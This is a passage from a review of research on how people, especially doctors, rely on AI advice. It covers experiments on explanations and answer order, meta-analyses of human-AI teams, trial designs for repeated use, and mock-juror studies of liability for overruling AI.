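*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on two tasks. In the first, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. A group of 27 answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence didn't rise. After they saw the explanation, they were more confident, though their accuracy was no higher, at 49%.

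In a second puzzle experiment, with 20 people in each group, neither explanations nor a list of probabilities for the possible answers significantly improved on the AI's answer alone. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16% of its wrong answers, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, but the difference could be due to chance.

Language-model explanations did much better on LSAT questions. Each of 80 people answered ten questions with an AI that was right about six of them.

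| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to judge an argument about it, so a careful reader can find the faulty step in a wrong explanation. To check an explanation in the puzzle experiments, people had to match words to shapes, which may have been as hard as solving the puzzle.

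The improvement in overall accuracy is fairly convincing, but the evidence on wrong answers is weaker. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, 47.5% and 27.5% represent 38 and 22 corrections out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. In the earlier LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, expert explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people there also saw the AI's confidence.

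Of the designs these researchers tested, only two have reasonable evidence of reducing overreliance without making people reject more good advice: ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions and the coloured routes in large mazes. The evidence for the mazes is indirect. People became more accurate overall even though 80% of the advice was right, which would have been difficult if they had also rejected much more of the good advice. In both tasks, people could see everything they needed to check the answer, whereas a doctor looking at a single image often can't.

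### Who answers first

Asking people for their own answer first is the easiest forcing design to add to existing software. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found some support for it outside medicine. The researchers gave 278 people an AI summary and customer reviews of four products, in varying order, and asked for their opinion after each. The AI summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

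Opinions about a camera or a dog lead have no right answer, so this experiment shows anchoring but not whether order affects accuracy. The medical evidence is less clear. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often and found the AI less useful, but took no longer. They may have rejected more wrong advice, more right advice, or both. Neither Pesapane's mammogram experiment nor the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues showed a clear effect of order. Answering first probably weakens an AI's influence somewhat, but nobody has shown that it reliably improves diagnoses.

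Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, found that doctors may not have time to make their own judgment before accepting an AI's. They observed and interviewed eye specialists at a Danish hospital who screened patients for retinal damage from diabetes. An AI labelled each image green, yellow or red according to how many signs of damage it had detected. Doctors normally spent about 15 seconds on an image, but only about 5 if all of a patient's images were green. The AI could detect only two kinds of damage, and one doctor recalled a green image that contained a large tumour.

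The researchers then showed six doctors a prototype that hid the AI's labels until the doctor had made a diagnosis, asked doctors to justify any abnormality they reported, and alerted them if the AI had found something when they had not. One doctor thought this would be the best way to work if time were unlimited, but said that "efficiency is king today". With ten images per patient, losing the green labels would add about 100 seconds for each healthy patient, or an hour for every 36 such patients. Fogliato's radiologists took no longer when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, perhaps because they were not using the AI to decide which images to skim.

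Four of the six doctors found the alert the most useful for avoiding missed details. It takes little time because it appears only when the doctor has found nothing and the AI disagrees. But it only protects patients from the doctor's oversights, not the AI's. Hiding the labels would address the danger that a green image makes a doctor careless, but doctors who relied on the labels objected to this change.

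Some doctors also disliked the feeling that the software was checking their work. Bach and colleagues suggest using such steps periodically instead of for every patient, which would save time and might keep doctors alert. They only asked doctors for their opinions and did not measure the benefits or the delays.

### What users ask for

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by it help decide how it should work. Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, carers, students and technical and administrative staff. Each workshop had between 20 and 29 people. Participants ranked kinds of transparency, set minimum requirements for five uses of AI, and voted on specific features.

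The right to request a human review of an automated decision ranked highest, with 84% of participants calling it essential. The figure was 68% each for an explanation of the main factors behind a decision, documentation of the training data, and the AI's confidence. Participants wanted more transparency for AI that recommends treatment than for AI that only gives patients information. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanations can and cannot do barely changed their requirements.

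Workshops like these can reveal which features people will refuse to use, and the Danish doctors' objections show why that matters. But the workshops can't show which features work. People may ask for explanations that make them easier to mislead, like the written ones that doctors and students ranked highest in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Human review may also protect people less than they expect, since the AI's answer can sway the reviewer too.

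Participants also voted on 151 proposed solutions. They accepted 79 unchanged and rejected only two outright. One rejected proposal was to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan, which would have let later readers know there was AI advice to check.

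## Pooled results and the conditions of real practice

Many of the experiments on explanations and interface designs had few participants or an artificial task, so any one result could be a fluke or apply only to that task. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many experiments to find what they have in common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

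The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. This analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 comparisons come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

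| People with AI, compared with | Experiments from 2020–2023 | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. The two analyses share almost no experiments, which makes the pattern more credible. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, because both analyses found signs that small experiments with favourable results are overrepresented. The loss in the second row may also be slightly overestimated, because when people and AI are about equally good, using the higher of their two noisy scores as the benchmark tends to set it too high.

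In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone (+0.46). Where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI (−0.54), though still better than people alone (+0.74). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been right more often if they had always followed it. People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust advice about it.

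### Explanations in the reviews

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to overall performance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. The result is good evidence against a large general benefit, but weak evidence about whether explanations prevent people from adopting an AI's errors. An explanation that makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong, can leave overall performance unchanged.

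With generative AI, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Explanations would have this effect if they simply persuaded people to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish causes.

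Reviews of medical research report more favourable results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies. Among those that measured each outcome directly, 76% reported that explanations had a positive effect on clinicians' understanding, 73% on their trust and 68% on their decisions. But the figure for decisions includes some of the AI's own effect. The review's examples include the neurosurgeons' 6-point gain in accuracy, of which at most 0.8 points came from the heat maps. Even that may partly reflect practice, because the surgeons saw the heat maps last.

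Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that researchers had deliberately misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to counter overreliance, such as contrasting arguments for different diagnoses. The evidence is also limited because the median study in the review had ten clinicians.

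Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and classed the results of 121 (86%) as positive. They warn that this figure doesn't measure how well AI works, because a positive result could be a faster reading time or a doctor's willingness to use the software. Of the 53 studies that included explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 found that these improved accuracy or made the AI easier to interpret, and 22, including some of the same studies, found that the format matters, with some formats adding mental effort or causing overreliance.

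Cognitive biases can affect the research as well as the people it studies. *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand et al., 2022) reviews 37 papers and maps four ways in which biases and explanations interact. Biases can influence how developers design explanations and can distort the results when users evaluate them. Explanations can reduce some of users' biases and make others worse. The distortion of evaluations could explain why explanations do so much better in studies of trust and understanding than in the few tests of safety. Doctors who find an explanation clear may rate it highly even if it led them to a wrong diagnosis.

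### Why experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how often researchers make the AI err. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, text explanations made lay people gain more when the AI was right and lose more when it was wrong. Taken at face value, the figures imply that, compared with the bare prediction, text would raise overall accuracy by about 2.5 points if the AI were right 80% of the time but lower it by almost a point if the AI were right half of the time. Two teams testing the same explanation on the same people could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they set different error rates.

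Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included feedback. The next table compares people who had AI and explanations with whichever did better alone, people or AI. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, which have a similar purpose to confidence intervals.

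| | Comparisons | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This makes sense, because a doctor who sees twenty heat maps along with the true diagnoses could learn that colour on the bones is associated with errors. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the 24 comparisons could differ from the rest in other ways. Their interval also includes zero.

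Feedback on a ward is also slower and less complete than in these experiments. When a patient recovers after unnecessary antibiotics, the recovery seems to confirm the diagnosis of pneumonia. The physicians in the drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues saw every outcome immediately and still believed the AI's labels, because they had treated the two groups differently.

Expertise and stakes also vary. Online workers benefited less from generative AI than other participants did, but in the older experiments the type of participant made no significant difference. Almost no experiment puts a patient at risk. A doctor responsible for a real patient may check the software's advice more carefully or be more afraid to overrule it.

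### Effects that change with use

A doctor may treat an AI's thousandth recommendation very differently from its first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI or other algorithmic advice and found that only 51 accounted for this possibility. They propose that trials estimate four effects at each point in time.

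Suppose a hospital measures the accuracy of four groups of doctors after six months. Those who have never had the AI are right in 70% of cases, and those who start using it that day are right in 78%. Doctors who have used it all along are right in 74%, and those who lose it that day after using it all along are right in 66%.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the AI, compared with never | +4 points |
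| Immediate | First use today, compared with never | +8 points |
| Habituation | Always had the AI, compared with first use today | −4 points |
| Skilling | Just lost the AI, compared with never | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-session experiment would measure something close to the immediate effect, and would show twice the benefit the hospital gets after six months. The negative habituation effect could mean that doctors have stopped checking the advice or that they have begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the doctors to find out which.

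Many trials instead switch the AI on or off at random for each case. In the example, such a trial would also show a gain of about 8 points. Some of the harm from habituation would appear in the assisted cases, but also in the unassisted ones, because the same doctors handle both and their unaided judgement has declined.

To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. It randomly assigns doctors to have the AI throughout, never have it, gain it partway through, or start with it and lose it partway through, with the timing of these changes staggered. This requires more doctors than a simple comparison, since each group contributes to only some of the estimates. It also assumes that one doctor's use of the AI does not affect another's decisions, which is doubtful in a department where colleagues discuss cases and read each other's notes.

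The skilling effect is the most interesting of the four for research on bias. A trial could distinguish lost skill from errors learned from the AI by calculating this effect separately for the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

### The work of checking

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but checking its output takes time. Strong and colleagues describe "hidden work" that measures of speed can miss. Clinicians verify the output, deal with false alarms, settle disagreements with the software, record their reasons and explain the result to colleagues or patients. If a department has already given each doctor more cases in expectation of the time saved, doctors can drop the checks more easily than any other work.

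Little research has examined this in practice. Only 11 of the 140 studies in the review focused on implementation, and few of the others followed patients to see whether they did better. The imaging review found only one study that tested AI advice with explanations during doctors' normal work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate AI's predictions and heat maps but did not change their diagnoses. Doctors who ignore an AI can't pick up its bias, but they also can't use its advice to help their patients. The result also suggests that doctors who change their answers in a survey may not change their diagnoses in a busy department.

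### Jurors and the doctor who overrules an AI

Doctors must also consider what will happen if they reject the AI's advice and turn out to be wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on experiments with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. The main experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its design.

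More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the other had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI made errors.

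In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and 50% did when the AI, like the radiologist, had missed the bleed. When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong helped the radiologist, cutting support for the patient from half to a third.

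In every version, the radiologist had missed a real abnormality, so the experiment shows what might happen to a radiologist who overrules a correct AI, but not to one who harms a patient by following a false alarm. The mock jurors also read a summary online, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The percentages don't predict real verdicts, but radiologists who read about them may still become more cautious.

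An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), covered both accepting and rejecting advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated it in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who had been harmed by chemotherapy. Her doctor had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, following or rejecting an AI's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

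| | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated a doctor's dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI agreed with it, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose about 0.75 points more reasonable when the AI agreed, but the 0.24-point difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. Among German adults, the AI's agreement made a significant difference only for the standard dose. All the averages were above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant did not consider a nonstandard dose unreasonable even without the AI's support.

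### Deference that an explanation cannot remove

Legal risk can make a doctor act on advice that they believe is wrong, as some of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would. The cost-benefit model of checking applies here too, but with the doctor's own gains and losses. A doctor who thinks that a marked spot is harmless has a personal reason to order another scan if

chance that the spot is real × personal loss from missing it > personal cost of ordering the scan.

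Ordering the scan is only a small burden for the doctor, because the patient has the scan and someone else pays for it. Suppose that burden is 1 unit and the loss from a lawsuit is 500. The doctor then has a reason to order the scan whenever the chance is above 0.2%. A good explanation might show that the AI has reacted to an artefact and correctly lower the doctor's estimate from 5% to 1%, but the doctor would still order the scan. The AI's mark also raises the doctor's potential loss, since jurors judge a doctor more harshly for missing something the software found.

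If the AI has a systematic bias, this deference affects some groups of patients more than others. Software that wrongly marks spots mostly in older people would lead to more unnecessary scans for them, even if every radiologist recognised the error.

Changing how doctors work with AI might reduce their legal risk. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by Bernstein's team, published in March 2026, in which 282 people read about the brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan twice in this way is a form of cognitive forcing, which a hospital might adopt for legal reasons even without proof that it improves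 diagnoses. But it takes more time, and according to the trade publication AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

The law could also change. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. This might be fair to doctors who had no way to detect an error. But if the shield covered doctors who follow bad advice and not those who reasonably reject good advice, it would give doctors one more reason to defer to AI.

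### AI that is more accurate than its users

Deference does less harm when the AI is better than the doctor, as the language model was in the 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning. Suppose an AI is right in 83% of very hard cases and a physician working alone is right in 36%.

If the physician and the AI make errors independently, only the AI is right in about 53 of 100 such cases, and only the physician in about 6. A physician who always followed the AI would correct about 53 errors and introduce about 6. One who switched to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where only the AI was right, and in 50% of those where only the physician was right, would finish with about 73 right answers, twice as many as without the AI but 10 fewer than the AI alone. The meta-analyses found the same pattern.

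To be more accurate than the AI, a physician would have to be very selective about which recommendations to reject. Even one who never gave up a right answer would have to accept more than 88% of the AI's corrections. When exactly one of the two is right, it is the AI about nine times in ten, so a sensible physician learns to doubt their own objections. A correct objection to a biased recommendation may feel no different from the mistaken ones, and an explanation would have to help the physician tell them apart.

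Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping people involved, even when the AI is more accurate, if they can prevent rare errors with very serious consequences. But people have few chances to learn from rare errors. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and all its errors affect one group, which makes up 5% of patients. It is then wrong for 40% of that group. A doctor who sees 1,000 patients a year will encounter 20 of these errors. If the doctor finds out the true diagnosis in only one case in ten, they will learn of about two errors, which will look like chance.

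A hospital with 50 such doctors would learn of about 100 errors in the same year, all in the same group of patients. It could detect the bias without any doctor having to recognize that a particular recommendation was wrong, as long as it recorded the AI's advice and compared it with what happened to each patient. Participants in the Geneva workshops rejected this kind of record for prescriptions and care plans.
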